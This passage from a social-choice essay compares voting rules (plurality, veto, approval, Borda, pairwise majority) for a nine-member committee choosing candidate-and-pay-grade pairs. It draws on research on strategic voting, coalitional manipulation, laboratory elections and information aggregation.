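Members of groups 1, 2 and 3 who vote sincerely veto Ben-high, which already has more than enough vetoes to lose. Each of them can use the veto better against the rival low-grade pair. If everyone reasons this way, groups 1 and 2 cast four vetoes against Ben-low, groups 3 and 4 cast five against Ada-low, and the two high-grade pairs tie with none. If the committee then draws lots, Ben-high has an even chance of winning, although six members rank it last.

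Plurality mainly gives members a reason to compromise. If both members of group 1 switch to Ada-low, that pair beats Ben-high by four votes to three. Groups 3 and 4 can then all vote for Ben-low, which wins by five votes to four. Strategic voting helps here because it turns a four-way split into a majority vote between the two leading pairs.

Majority voting on pairs is harder to exploit in this committee. Ben-low beats every other pair, and groups 1 and 2 already vote against it in both of its 5–4 wins. The only win they can overturn is its 6–3 win against Ben-high. If two members of these groups rank Ben-high above Ben-low, Ben-high wins that contest 5–4, which creates a cycle. Under Black's rule, which uses Borda to settle cycles, Ada-low then wins with 17 points to Ben-low's 14. One member cannot do this alone. A single member of group 4 can undo it by ranking Ben-low above Ben-high,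 which makes Ben-low the Condorcet winner again.

### Approval: where to draw the line

Under approval, a member can often vote strategically without misreporting anything. Suppose the members expect either Ada-low or Ben-low to win. Each member marks whichever of the two they prefer, plus any pair they like even more. Group 1 marks both of Ada's pairs, group 2 marks only Ada-low, group 3 marks only Ben-low, and group 4 marks both of Ben's pairs. Ben-low wins with five marks, followed by Ada-low with four, Ben-high with three and Ada-high with two.

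All these ballots are sincere, and the result is stable. Groups 1 and 2 have already marked Ada-low and left Ben-low unmarked, so they cannot widen the gap between the two by exaggerating their preferences.

The choice is harder when more than one close race seems possible. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, use a model in which voters consider only near-ties between two options. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the perceived chance of a near-tie between options *i* and *j*, *u* is the value a voter places on an option and *v* is the number of points the voter gives it, the voter chooses the ballot that maximises the sum, over every two options, of

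*p*ᵢⱼ(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ).

Suppose a member of group 4 values Ben-high at 10, Ben-low at 7 and Ada-low at 2. Marking Ben-low could help it beat Ada-low, which would gain the member 5 points, but could also help it beat Ben-high, which would lose the member 3. If no other close race matters, the member should mark Ben-low unless a near-tie between Ben-high and Ben-low is more than 5/3 times as likely as one between Ben-low and Ada-low. If all three members of group 4 overestimate Ben-high's chances and mark it alone, Ben-low drops to two marks and Ada-low wins with four.

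A member who has four or more levels of preference can sometimes gain by skipping a pair she prefers to one she marks, so strategic approval ballots are not always sincere. Strategic voting under approval can also elect an option that every member likes less than another. *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta, 2015) gives an example with six voters who all prefer *a* to *c*. Three rank the options *b*, *a*, *c* and three rank them *a*, *c*, *b*. Given the values in the example, the first three do best to mark only *b*, and the other three do best to mark both *a* and *c*. All three options tie with three marks, so *c* may win. Under veto, strategic voters would elect *a*.

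### Who seems to have a chance

How members vote strategically depends on which options they think can win, and those beliefs can be self-fulfilling. Myerson (2002), in *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games*, studies how different voting rules encourage such self-fulfilling beliefs. The model has three candidates and a large electorate whose size is random. Each voter gives 1 point to one candidate, 0 to another and either *A* or *B* points to the third. Plurality sets both *A* and *B* to 0, Borda sets both to ½, and veto sets both to 1. Approval sets *A* to 0 and *B* to 1, so a voter can give the third candidate either 0 points or 1.

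Rules that mainly reward first places, such as plurality, can keep a candidate whom everyone likes from winning. De Sinopoli and colleagues reproduce the problem with a fixed number of voters. Suppose eight members all rank Ada-low first. Four put Ada-high second and Ben-low last, and the other four do the reverse. If they all believe that the race is between Ada-high and Ben-low, each votes for their second choice, and the two tie 4–4. Nobody switches to Ada-low, because a member who did so would make their last choice win.

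The nine-member committee can have the same problem. If everyone expects a race between Ada-high and Ben-high, Ada-high wins 6–3 under plurality. The Condorcet winner, Ben-low, gets no votes, and no member can change the result alone.

Rules that mainly penalise last places have the opposite fault. Suppose nine members are choosing among Ada-low, Ben-low and Ben-high by veto, and all rank Ben-high last. Three of them value Ada-low at 3, Ben-low at 1 and Ben-high at 0, so they vote against Ben-low, the main rival to their favourite. Another three have the reverse values for the two low-grade pairs and vote against Ada-low. The remaining three vote against Ben-high, and all three pairs tie. If one of the first three members voted against Ben-high instead, Ben-low would win, which is worth 1 to that member, while the tie is worth 4/3 on average. They therefore keep voting against Ben-low, and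 Ben-high still has a one-in-three chance of winning even though everyone ranks it last.

Veto can even elect a Condorcet loser for certain. In another of De Sinopoli and colleagues' examples, two voters rank the options *a*, *c*, *b*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. Given how much each voter values the options, all five reason strategically and vote against their last choice. Option *c* has only one vote against it and wins, although it would lose 3–2 to either of the others in a head-to-head vote.

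Myerson's 1998 working paper also covers elections in which two of the three candidates take the same position. When voters treat those two alike, the outcome matches majority rule only under scoring rules that balance rewarding first-place rankings against punishing last-place ones. Similar options are common when a committee lists the same candidate at several grades, so this result counts against both plurality and veto.

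### Ruling out ballots that make no sense

Another way to predict strategic votes is to remove the ballots that no sensible member would cast. A ballot is dominated if some other ballot never gives the member a worse result and sometimes gives a better one. Once members know that their colleagues will avoid dominated ballots, more ballots may become dominated. These are removed too, and the process repeats until no dominated ballots remain.

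Basteck, in *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, asks which rules still give good results when members reason like this about three options. Borda is the only positional scoring rule that passes two tests:

- If everyone has the same favourite, it wins.
- If everyone agrees which option is worst, the majority's choice between the other two wins.

Suppose first, second and third place earn 1, *s* and 0 points. If *s* is below ½ and everyone's favourite is *a*, voters might still give their full point to their second choice. If half give it to *b* and half to *c*, those two average ½ each while *a* averages at most *s*, so *a* loses. If *s* is above ½ and everyone ranks *c* last, the supporters of *a* and *b* might all put *c* in second place to hurt each other's candidate. Then *c* averages *s* and beats both. Borda's value of ½ is the only one that avoids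 both problems.

Approval also passes both tests, as well as a stronger one that Borda fails. The stronger test requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the majority's choice between the remaining two wins.

The difference matters if pay policy removes Ben-high from the committee's list. Five members then rank the remaining pairs Ben-low, Ada-low, Ada-high, in that order. Under approval, Ben-low gets at least five marks and Ada-high at most four, so Ada-high cannot win. Members can therefore treat the vote as a contest between Ada-low and Ben-low, which Ben-low wins 5–4. Under Borda, Basteck's conditions do not rule out any of the three pairs.

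Under approval voting, an option can become less certain to win when a voter ranks it higher. Basteck shows this with nine voters. Two rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, four rank them *b*, *a*, *c* and three rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Option *c* can get at most three marks and *b* is sure of four, so voters can rule out *c*, and *a* then beats *b* 5–4. If one of the four who ranked *b* first moves *a* up to first place, *b* is sure of only three marks. Voters can then no longer rule out *c*, and *a* is no longer certain to win. Borda never has this fault with three options.

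### How many honest votes a lie is worth

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares lying on a ballot with finding like-minded people to vote honestly. A rule's "manipulation leverage" is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to guarantee that voter a result at least as good as the best lie would give.

The member of group 4 made Ben-low the Borda winner by voting dishonestly. Adding one copy of that member's honest ballot would produce an 18–18 tie between Ada-low and Ben-low, and adding two would make Ben-low the winner by 20 to 19. If ties go to Ada-low, the dishonest ballot therefore changes the winner just as two additional honest ballots would.

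With *m* options, Borda's leverage is *m* − 2, however many people vote. An honest ballot gives a preferred option at least one point more than a rival, and the most extreme ballot gives it *m* − 1 points more. Lying therefore adds at most *m* − 2 points to the option's advantage, and *m* − 2 extra copies of the honest ballot would add at least as much, since each adds at least one point.

Plurality's leverage is half of *n* − 1, rounded up, where *n* is the number of voters. Suppose that in a committee of nine, four members favour Ada-low, four favour Ben-low, and the ninth ranks Ada-high first and Ada-low second. Ties go to Ben-low. The ninth member can make Ada-low win by voting for it. If the ninth member voted honestly for Ada-high instead, four more honest votes for Ada-high would be needed to get a result at least as good.

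Under veto, there is no limit to how many honest votes one strategic vote can be worth. A member of group 1 can break the tie between the low-grade pairs by voting against Ben-low. Adding any number of honest members with the same preferences would not break the tie, because they would all vote against Ben-high.

For nine members, the values are:

| Rule | Leverage with 4 pairs | Leverage with 12 pairs |
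|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | 10 |
| Plurality | 4 | 4 |
| Black's rule | Up to 8 | Up to 8 |
| Veto | No limit | No limit |

Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats all voters equally and lets any option win can guarantee a leverage below *m* − 2 for electorates of every size. This strongly supports Borda in large elections, but in a committee of nine, Borda's leverage is lower than plurality's only if the list has five pairs or fewer.

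The measure is a poor guide to how often a member can gain, because it considers only the worst case. Committee members also can't bring in extra voters who agree with them. The figures are better read as a measure of how much one strategic ballot can distort a count. Approval does not fit the definition easily, since a member may have several honest ballots to copy.

### Groups acting together

Borda does much worse when members can coordinate. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calculates when some group of voters can change the result to one they all prefer. In the model, each voter independently adopts a shared reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. As the electorate grows, the chance that some group can gain approaches 1 if θ is below the rule's critical value and 0 if it is above, so a rule with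 a lower critical value is more resistant.

| Rule | Critical value for *m* options | 4 pairs | 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin and Nanson | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Black's rule | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Borda | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values for plurality and Borda follow from a short calculation. Let *x* be first and *y* second in the reference ranking. Half of the random voters, or (1 − θ)/2 of all voters, prefer *y* to *x*. Under plurality with four options, *x* gets θ + (1 − θ)/4 of the votes. If θ is below 1/5, the voters who prefer *y* to *x* can defeat *x* by all voting for *y*.

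Under Borda, the group's members rank *y* first and *x* last, so each gives *y* a three-point advantage. The other random voters give *x* an average advantage of 5/3 points, and each voter with the reference ranking gives *x* a one-point advantage. The group therefore succeeds if 3(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (5/3)(1 − θ)/2, that is, if θ < 2/5. With more options, members can rank *x* further below *y*, so the critical value of θ rises.

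A single voter has little leverage under Borda because they can exaggerate only slightly, but many small exaggerations add up. A committee that expects members to form voting blocs should give more weight to Durand's results.

Durand tested the predictions on film ratings from Netflix and on American ranked-choice elections. With five candidates, the predicted order of the rules closely matched the observed order in both datasets. Veto was highly vulnerable to strategic voting in both, although less so than predicted when there were fewer candidates. The model may overstate veto's vulnerability because it gives the leading candidate no advantage in avoiding last places. All the elections in the data had at least 1,000 voters, so the critical values are not probabilities for a committee of nine.

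Durand's study leaves out approval, but *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) includes it in computer simulations of eight rules. Borda and approval were among the four most vulnerable to strategic voting, and plurality was the most vulnerable to one form of it, compromising. The result for approval is hard to interpret because it depends on which of a voter's sincere ballots the simulation starts from.

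Teplova and Ianovski try to avoid assumptions about probability. They count one rule as more manipulable than another only if a single voter can manipulate it at every combination of rankings where a single voter can manipulate the other. They find that this test cannot rank any two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top *k* options but use different values of *k*, and that it can seldom rank Borda counts that score different numbers of places. Any ranking of rules by manipulability therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

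A bloc also has to know that its plan will work. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) considers groups that know which results their own ballots could produce but not how anyone else will vote. It calls a joint misreport obvious if it removes a possible result that all the members rank below everything still possible, or adds one that they all rank above everything previously possible. Under plurality, or any rule that always elects a majority's favourite, no group of four in a committee of nine has an obvious manipulation, but some groups of five do. To be sure of gaining, smaller groups need some idea of how their colleagues will vote.

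### Laboratory elections

Forsythe and colleagues tested plurality, approval and Borda in an experiment at the University of Iowa. They held six sessions with 28 students in each, two sessions per rule, with opinion polls before the elections in one of the two. Students voted in groups of 14. Each group held eight elections, and the students then moved to new groups, for a total of 288 elections. What they earned depended on who won:

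| Voters | If Orange won | If Green won | If Blue won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Everyone knew these payoffs and how many voters had each set, but not which students had which set. Blue would lose 8–6 to either rival in a two-way vote, but would win a sincere plurality vote with six votes to four for each rival. Burying could also elect Blue under Borda. If all eight Orange and Green supporters gave their second-place point to Blue to hurt each other's candidate, Blue would get 20 of the 42 points.

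Blue occasionally won under all three rules, with and without polls. Under plurality, the contest usually narrowed to two candidates, while approval and Borda often produced close three-way races. Students with identical payoffs often cast different ballots. By the end of a series of elections, most votes in a group were consistent with one equilibrium, but different groups settled on different ones.

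Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) found in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* that polls significantly reduced how often the Condorcet loser won. Voters in the majority also used past elections to coordinate. The winner was usually whichever of the majority's two candidates was listed first on the ballot. This suggests that the order in which a chair prints the pairs might influence the result.

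Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation in laboratory Borda elections, even among voters who knew they had better information than others about the group's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when voters also learned how the others had voted. A dislike of unequal payoffs played a negligible role, so uncertainty about how others would vote seems to explain the low rates better than fairness does.

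*Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, approval and Borda using a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Sincere votes were most common under plurality and least common under Borda. The same was true of best responses, meaning ballots that served the voter as well as possible given how others voted. This need not contradict Kube and Puppe, since Borda voters may depart from their true rankings more often than plurality voters but still do so fairly rarely. The results suggest that people who try to vote strategically under Borda often misjudge which ballot would serve them best.

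Most of these experiments used groups larger than a typical appointments committee or were not designed to study small groups. *Voting for Compromises* comes closer to a committee's situation, reporting 5,400 decisions by laboratory voters in groups of six, who used plurality, Borda and one other method. Online experiments with groups of 30 and 1,200 replicated the results, so findings from larger groups may be useful for small ones.

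### Are students with assigned payoffs like a committee?

The students in Iowa probably differed from a real committee more in what they knew and how often they voted than in group size. They knew everyone's payoffs exactly, but a committee member has to infer colleagues' rankings from what they say, and a colleague may exaggerate. The students also had eight chances to learn how their group voted, while a committee usually fills a post once and has new candidates for the next one.

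Members who have worked together for years often know who backs Ada and who worries about the budget, and they can agree on a joint plan before the meeting. That makes them more like Durand's coalitions than voters acting alone. In the model in *Equilibrium and effectiveness of two-parameter scoring rules*, by contrast, voters' preferences among three options are private, and voters vote sincerely in every equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy. Familiarity may therefore encourage strategic voting by making colleagues' ballots easier to predict.

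Serving on a real committee can also discourage strategic voting. A student who buried Green faced no consequences outside the laboratory, but a committee member who ranks a strong candidate last may have to explain this to colleagues, and perhaps work with that candidate afterwards. A secret ballot removes much of that pressure. None of these experiments measured the pressure or observed a real appointments committee, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

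Kube and Puppe's result gives a committee a practical reason to collect all ballots at once. If members call out their Borda rankings around the table, the last to speak knows how everyone else has voted and can use Teplova and Ianovski's method to work out which false ranking would help them most.

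## When members agree on the aim but know different things

So far, members have ranked the pairs differently because they want different things. But nine people who all want the best appointment for the money could still disagree, because one has read the references and another knows the market rate. The committee then has to combine what its members know. How well it does this depends on how much information each ballot can record and how well the count uses it.

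### How much a ballot can record

One measure of how much information a ballot can hold is the number of different ballots a member can cast. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the ballot's capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Rule | Ballots for *m* pairs | 4 pairs | 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | *m* | 4 (2 bits) | 12 (3.6 bits) |
| Veto | *m* | 4 (2 bits) | 12 (3.6 bits) |
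| Approval | 2^*m* − 1 | 15 (3.9 bits) | 4,095 (12.0 bits) |
| Borda | *m*! | 24 (4.6 bits) | 479,001,600 (28.8 bits) |

(The approval figure treats marking every pair and marking none as one ballot, because they have the same effect.)

With four pairs, an approval ballot can convey almost as much information as a Borda ballot. A sincere approval ballot with two marks leaves only four possible rankings, while a plurality or veto ballot leaves six. With 12 pairs, a Borda ballot can convey far more than an approval ballot, but the extra detail is useful only if the member knows enough to rank all 12.

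Separate votes on three candidates and four grades also allow 12 different ballots (3 × 4), but members can't use any of them to recommend, for example, the top grade for Ada and the bottom grade for Ben. If members could name a favourite candidate and the right grade for each of the three, there would be 192 possible ballots (3 × 4³), so each ballot could carry up to 7.6 bits of information.

### Two members who each know half the answer

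Suppose Ada is the better candidate, and the right grade is high for Ada and low for Ben. One member knows from the references which candidate is better, and another knows the right grade for each. The other seven know nothing useful and leave their ballots blank.

Under approval voting, the member who has read the references marks Ada-high and Ada-low. The pay expert marks Ada-high and Ben-low. Ada-high wins with two marks. Marking pairs this way leads to the right one whatever the two members know.

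Under plurality, the first member has to guess the grade and the second the candidate. If every combination of facts is equally likely, the right pair wins at most half the time. Veto does no better, because two votes against pairs leave at least two others tied.

Under Borda, both members also have to rank pairs they cannot tell apart, and an unlucky order can spoil the result. If one submits Ada-low, Ada-high, Ben-low, Ben-high and the other submits Ben-low, Ada-high, Ada-low, Ben-high, three pairs tie with four points each.

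Voting on the candidate and the pay grade separately on one ballot fails here because the pay expert does not know which candidate's grade to vote for. Voting on the candidate first solves this problem as well as approval voting does.

### The jury theorem

When there are only two options, a majority vote can combine knowledge very well. Suppose one option really is better, and each of *n* members independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

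*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*. The Condorcet jury theorem is that if *p* is above ½ (and below 1), a majority of three or more members is more likely to be right than any one of them, and that *P* approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right two times in three, a committee of three is right 74 per cent of the time, and a committee of nine 85.5 per cent.

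Both assumptions matter. If each member is right only one time in three, the majority of nine is right 14.5 per cent of the time. If all nine rely on the same reference, they all make the same mistake when it is misleading, so the vote is no more reliable than one member.

The theorem does not apply directly to several pairs, because being better than a random guess is no longer enough. With four pairs, a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time. Suppose each member has a 35 per cent chance of naming the best pair but a 40 per cent chance of naming one particular wrong pair. Under plurality, a larger committee is then more likely to choose that wrong pair. This cannot happen with two options, because a member who does better than a random guess is more likely to name the right option than the wrong one.

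Strategic voting can also waste members' knowledge. Under plurality, if members vote only for one of the two leading pairs, their votes no longer reflect what they know about the other pairs.

Goertz and Maniquet (2011), in *On the informational efficiency of simple scoring rules*, study large elections with three candidates and a random number of voters. They find that no simple scoring rule reliably combines voters' information efficiently, even when voters have dichotomous preferences and there is always a Condorcet winner. Only approval voting meets their weaker test, that a rule have at least one efficient equilibrium.

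### More ballots and the best equilibrium

A more general argument for approval comes from Ahn and Oliveros (2016), in *Approval Voting and Scoring Rules with Common Values*. In their model, the facts that determine which option is best are uncertain, and each voter receives a private piece of evidence about them. Given the facts, one voter's evidence is independent of another's. All voters place the same value on each option once the facts are known, so they differ only in their evidence. A voting plan assigns a ballot, or a random choice among ballots, to each piece of evidence a voter might receive. The argument has three steps:

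1. Take the best plan that everyone could follow under approval, meaning the one with the highest expected value. Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that when voters share the same values, such a plan is an equilibrium, so no voter can improve the expected result by departing from it.
2. Voters can copy any plurality plan under approval by marking one option. They can copy any veto plan by marking every option except one. The copied plan gives the same results as the original.
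3. The best approval plan is at least as good as any copied plan. Approval therefore has an equilibrium at least as good as any under plurality or veto in which everyone follows the same plan.

The first step is easiest to see if members may follow different plans, as the two experts above do. No member can improve the expected result by changing their part of the best joint plan, because the changed plan would then be better than the best one.

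This result holds for a committee of nine as well as for an electorate of millions, and Ahn and Oliveros note that it extends beyond the three options in their model. The reasoning favours any rule that adds useful ballots. Suppose the committee let members give each pair any whole number of points from 0 to 3. Members could then copy approval ballots by using only 0 and 3, and Borda ballots by using each number once, so the best equilibrium would be at least as good as under either rule. Members who share an aim have no reason to exaggerate their scores, so the earlier objection to adding up scores does not apply here.

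Ahn and Oliveros compare only the best equilibria, and members may not reach them. If all nine mark only Ben-high, no single member can change the result, so this is an equilibrium even if everyone's evidence favours another pair.

### Why the comparison with Borda needs large numbers

Voters cannot copy a Borda ballot exactly under approval voting. With three options, Borda can be scored as 1, ½ and 0, but an approval ballot cannot give an option half a point. Ahn and Oliveros approximate the Borda ballot by having each voter toss a coin and mark their top two options on heads or only their first on tails. The second option then gets half a point on average.

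The same method works for other point values. If a rule gives the second option *X* points, the voter marks it with probability *X*. Ahn and Oliveros consider rules that let voters choose between two values of *X*, both strictly between 0 and 1. With three options, these rules can allow 12 different ballots, compared with six useful ones under approval, but random marking still reproduces the expected points.

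In a large electorate, the randomness of the coin tosses averages out. So if voters have a plan under Borda, or another of these rules, that elects the best option with probability approaching 1, they also have one under approval. McLennan's argument then implies that some approval equilibrium does at least as well.

Luck matters much more in a committee than in a large electorate. If nine members all rank Ada-low second among three pairs, it gets 4½ Borda points on this scale. If each member instead tosses a coin to decide whether to approve it, it gets 4½ marks on average, with a standard deviation of 1½, which could easily change the winner. With 900 voters, the average is 450 and the standard deviation only 15. The theorem therefore gives a committee of nine no reason to expect better results from approval than from Borda. It also doesn't cover rules that are neither approval nor scoring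 rules, such as two-way majority votes.

### A divided majority in the laboratory

Bouton and Castanheira (2012), in *One Person, Many Votes*, study a harder problem, in which most voters agree that option C is the worst but have different information about whether A or B is best. A minority supports C, which may win if the majority splits its votes between A and B, as Blue could in the Iowa experiment. In large electorates, approval voting has only one equilibrium, which elects the option the majority would choose with full information. Plurality can have several equilibria, some of them much worse.

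Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, tested a version of this problem with 432 students at the University of Bonn. They divided the students into 36 groups of 12, and each group used one voting rule for 100 rounds. In each round:

- A computer secretly chose a red jar or a blue jar, with equal probability.
- Each student saw one ball from the jar. In the main versions, two-thirds of the balls matched the jar's colour.
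- The students voted for red, blue or grey, and the computer added seven or nine votes for grey.
- Every student in the group earned €2 if the jar's colour won, €1.10 if the other jar colour won, and €0.20 if grey won.

Average earnings per round, in cents, were:

| Votes for grey | Rounds | Plurality | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1–50 | 137 | 167 |
| 7 | 51–100 | 139 | 184 |
| 9 | 1–50 | 101 | 147 |
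| 9 | 51–100 | 148 | 169 |

A group that ignored its evidence and always voted for blue would have averaged 155 cents, because blue was right half the time. Groups using plurality averaged less than that in all of these versions. With seven votes for grey, students using plurality voted for the colour they had seen about 91 per cent of the time. This used their evidence but sometimes let grey win.

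With nine votes for grey, all six plurality groups settled on one colour and voted for it whatever they saw, but they took between 21 and 83 rounds to do so reliably. Grey still won 10 per cent of the last 50 rounds. A committee votes only once, so the earlier rounds may be the better guide, and approval's advantage with nine grey votes was larger in those rounds.

Under approval, students could support both red and blue against grey. They did so on 23 per cent of ballots when grey had seven votes and on 49 per cent when it had nine. Many students either always marked both colours or always marked only the colour they had seen.

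Such a division of labour can work well. If three students always mark both colours and the other nine mark only the one they have seen, red and blue share 15 marks, so one of them gets at least eight and beats grey's seven. The winner is the colour that most of the nine saw, which is right 85.5 per cent of the time, the same as for a jury of nine choosing between two options.

Approval also did better when the evidence was uneven. In one version with seven votes for grey, eight of the nine balls in the blue jar were blue, but only six of the nine in the red jar were red. Students using approval averaged 193 cents in the last 50 rounds, compared with 172 under plurality.

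These results are good evidence for choosing approval over plurality when a majority faces this problem. Bouton and colleagues did not test Borda, veto or two-way majority votes, and the minority in their experiment was large enough to win if the majority split.

### Which pair is most likely to be best?

Another approach takes the rankings as given and uses them to estimate which pair is best. Condorcet assumed that there is a correct ranking, which each voter sees imperfectly. In the usual version of this model, a voter compares the options two at a time and gets each comparison right with a probability *p* above ½. If the answers form a cycle, the voter starts again.

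Condorcet argued that the Condorcet winner, as it is now known, is the option most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, shows that this is not strictly true and that Borda sometimes gives a better estimate. Condorcet was right, however, that the most likely complete ranking is the one that disagrees with the fewest of the voters' comparisons, now called the Kemeny ranking.

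Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, think Young's analysis of the best single option is flawed, and they describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues. If voters are barely better than guessing, the option most likely to be best is always a Borda winner. If voters are almost always right, that option is always at the top of a Kemeny ranking, so it is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

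The nine-member committee is a useful test, because Borda elects Ada-low and the Condorcet winner is Ben-low. Suppose all nine rankings are attempts at the same correct ranking, and every ranking was equally likely to be correct beforehand. The probability of a ranking is then proportional to φ^*d*, where φ = (1 − *p*)/*p* and *d* is the number of times the members' comparisons disagree with it. Adding up the six rankings that put each pair first gives the probability that it is best:

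| Chance of getting each comparison right | Ada-low | Ben-low | Ada-high | Ben-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 40% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| 67 per cent | 41% | 57% | 1% | Under 1% |

Ben-low overtakes Ada-low when *p* reaches about 59 per cent. If members are close to guessing, each vote in a two-way contest is weak evidence, and a vote against one rival is about as informative as a vote against another. The best guide is therefore the total number of votes across all contests, which is the Borda score. If members are more accurate, Ada-low's 7–2 win over Ada-high leaves little doubt about that comparison, and the size of the win adds little, so the 5–4 result between Ada-low and Ben-low matters more.

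Elkind and Shah also consider cases where the correct comparisons may themselves form a cycle, as they might when options differ in both quality and cost. Their formula gives the same crossover point for the nine members, about 59 per cent.

The main weakness of this model for candidate-grade pairs is that it treats mistakes in different comparisons as nearly independent, but a member who overrates Ada will probably rank both of her pairs too high. The model also treats every disagreement as a mistake, so it does not apply if group 4 cares less about the budget than group 2 does.

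Approval ballots raise a similar question, because counting marks ignores which pairs a member marked together. Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, study voters who must all mark the same number of options. In an example adapted from theirs, five members each mark two pairs:

- Two mark Ada-high and Ben-low.
- One marks Ada-low and Ben-high.
- One marks Ada-low and Ada-high.
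- One marks Ada-low and Ben-low.

Ada-low, Ada-high and Ben-low each have three marks. In the model of mistakes described above, all three are equally likely to be best. But in three other models, which measure the distance between rankings differently, Ada-high and Ben-low are more likely to be best than Ada-low.

Procaccia and Shah find that counting marks is usually close to optimal on real data. Plurality and veto counts avoid the problem because each ballot singles out only one option. Under mild conditions, the winner under either rule is the option most likely to be best given the ballots, although these ballots record less information.

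### What discussion changes

If all nine members share an aim and tell one another everything they know, they should have the same evidence and rank the pairs the same way. Plurality, Borda and two-way majority votes then all elect the top-ranked pair. Approval does so only if members approve just that pair, since approving their top two would tie them. Under veto, sincere voting leaves three pairs tied, because all nine members vote against the same one.

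Discussion also helps when only some members share an aim. Suppose four members will vote for Ben-high whatever happens. The other five want the better of Ada-low and Ben-low. The two options are equally likely to be better, and each of the five has evidence that is right two times in three.

- Under plurality without discussion, the five can be sure of defeating Ben-high only by agreeing in advance to name the same pair, which will be the better one half the time.
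- Under approval without discussion, four of them can mark both low-grade pairs while the fifth marks only the one their evidence favours. That pair wins with five marks and is the better one 67 per cent of the time.
- If the five share their evidence honestly and all support the pair that most of it favours, they choose the better one 79 per cent of the time under either rule.

Some experimental evidence supports this effect. Bouton and colleagues cite a study by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv in which discussion before a vote between two options improved the results and made the voting rule matter much less.

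But discussion can also lead members to ignore their own evidence. If eight members do so and follow the first speaker, the committee's chance of choosing correctly between two options falls from 85.5 per cent to 67 per cent. The chair can reduce this risk by circulating the references and salary data, and asking members for any other evidence, before anyone names a favourite.

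## Matching the rule to the committee

A committee can choose its procedure by answering six questions, preferably before anyone has applied.

1. Does anyone's choice of grade depend on the candidate, or their choice of candidate on the grade? If neither does, the committee can vote separately, and if only one does, it can take the independent question first. If both do, it needs a joint vote, and the remaining questions help it choose a rule.
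2. How many pairs are there, and how many members? With up to about eight pairs, members can rank them all and every rule is available. A longer list favours approval, because a member can judge each pair without placing it among all the others. Veto needs more members than pairs, since on a longer list one vote can defeat a pair that everyone else likes.
3. Do members want different things, or do they want the same thing and know different facts? A shared aim favours approval, after members have pooled their evidence. Opposed interests favour two-way majority votes, where nobody can gain weight by exaggerating how much they dislike a pair.
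4. Will members vote strategically, and do they know one another's views? Borda is most attractive when members cannot predict their colleagues' ballots or would not exploit them. If members know who supports whom, majority voting on pairs is safer.
5. Must a minority be able to stop a result it cannot accept? With nine members and four pairs, veto gives this power to any three. If the committee only wants to avoid a winner that most members rank last, Borda is enough, and so is majority voting with Borda as a fallback.
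6. Who fixes the list? If it comes from a published pay scale, this question rules nothing out. If the chair or one faction can add or withdraw pairs late, majority voting is the least exposed.

Letting someone change the list has long been a danger. Brandt and colleagues retell a letter from AD 105 in which the Roman senator Pliny the Younger described a vote on whether to acquit, banish or execute some prisoners. Acquittal, which Pliny favoured, had the most supporters but no majority, so it would have won a plurality vote on all three options. A senator who wanted harsh punishment then withdrew the proposal to execute, its supporters moved to banishment, and banishment won. Banishment would have beaten acquittal in a two-way vote whether or not execution stayed on the list.

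The answers may point to different rules. The hardest conflict arises when a committee wants to protect a minority but expects strategic votes, because strategic voters can easily exploit veto. That committee would do better to adopt rules that keep options likely to draw objections off the list, such as any salary above that of existing staff with the same experience. In other conflicts, strategic voting and control of the list should usually count for most, because a rule's other merits matter little if one person can steer the result.

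| Rule | Suitable conditions | Characteristic failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | Separable preferences | The two winning halves make a pair that most members dislike | Members ask "For which candidate?" when voting on the grade |
| Plurality | Two pairs, or one clear favourite | Similar pairs split their support | The winner has far fewer than half the votes |
| Majority, two pairs at a time | Opposed interests, members who know one another's views, a disputed list | A cycle | Every pair loses at least one contest |
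| Veto | Few pairs, and serious objections to some of them | Ties, or a bland winner | Several pairs have no votes against them |
| Approval | A long list, or a shared aim | The result depends on where members draw the line | Members mark very different numbers of pairs |
| Borda | A short, fixed list and mostly sincere members | Burying, or a winner that changes with the list | Each side ranks the other's leading pair last |

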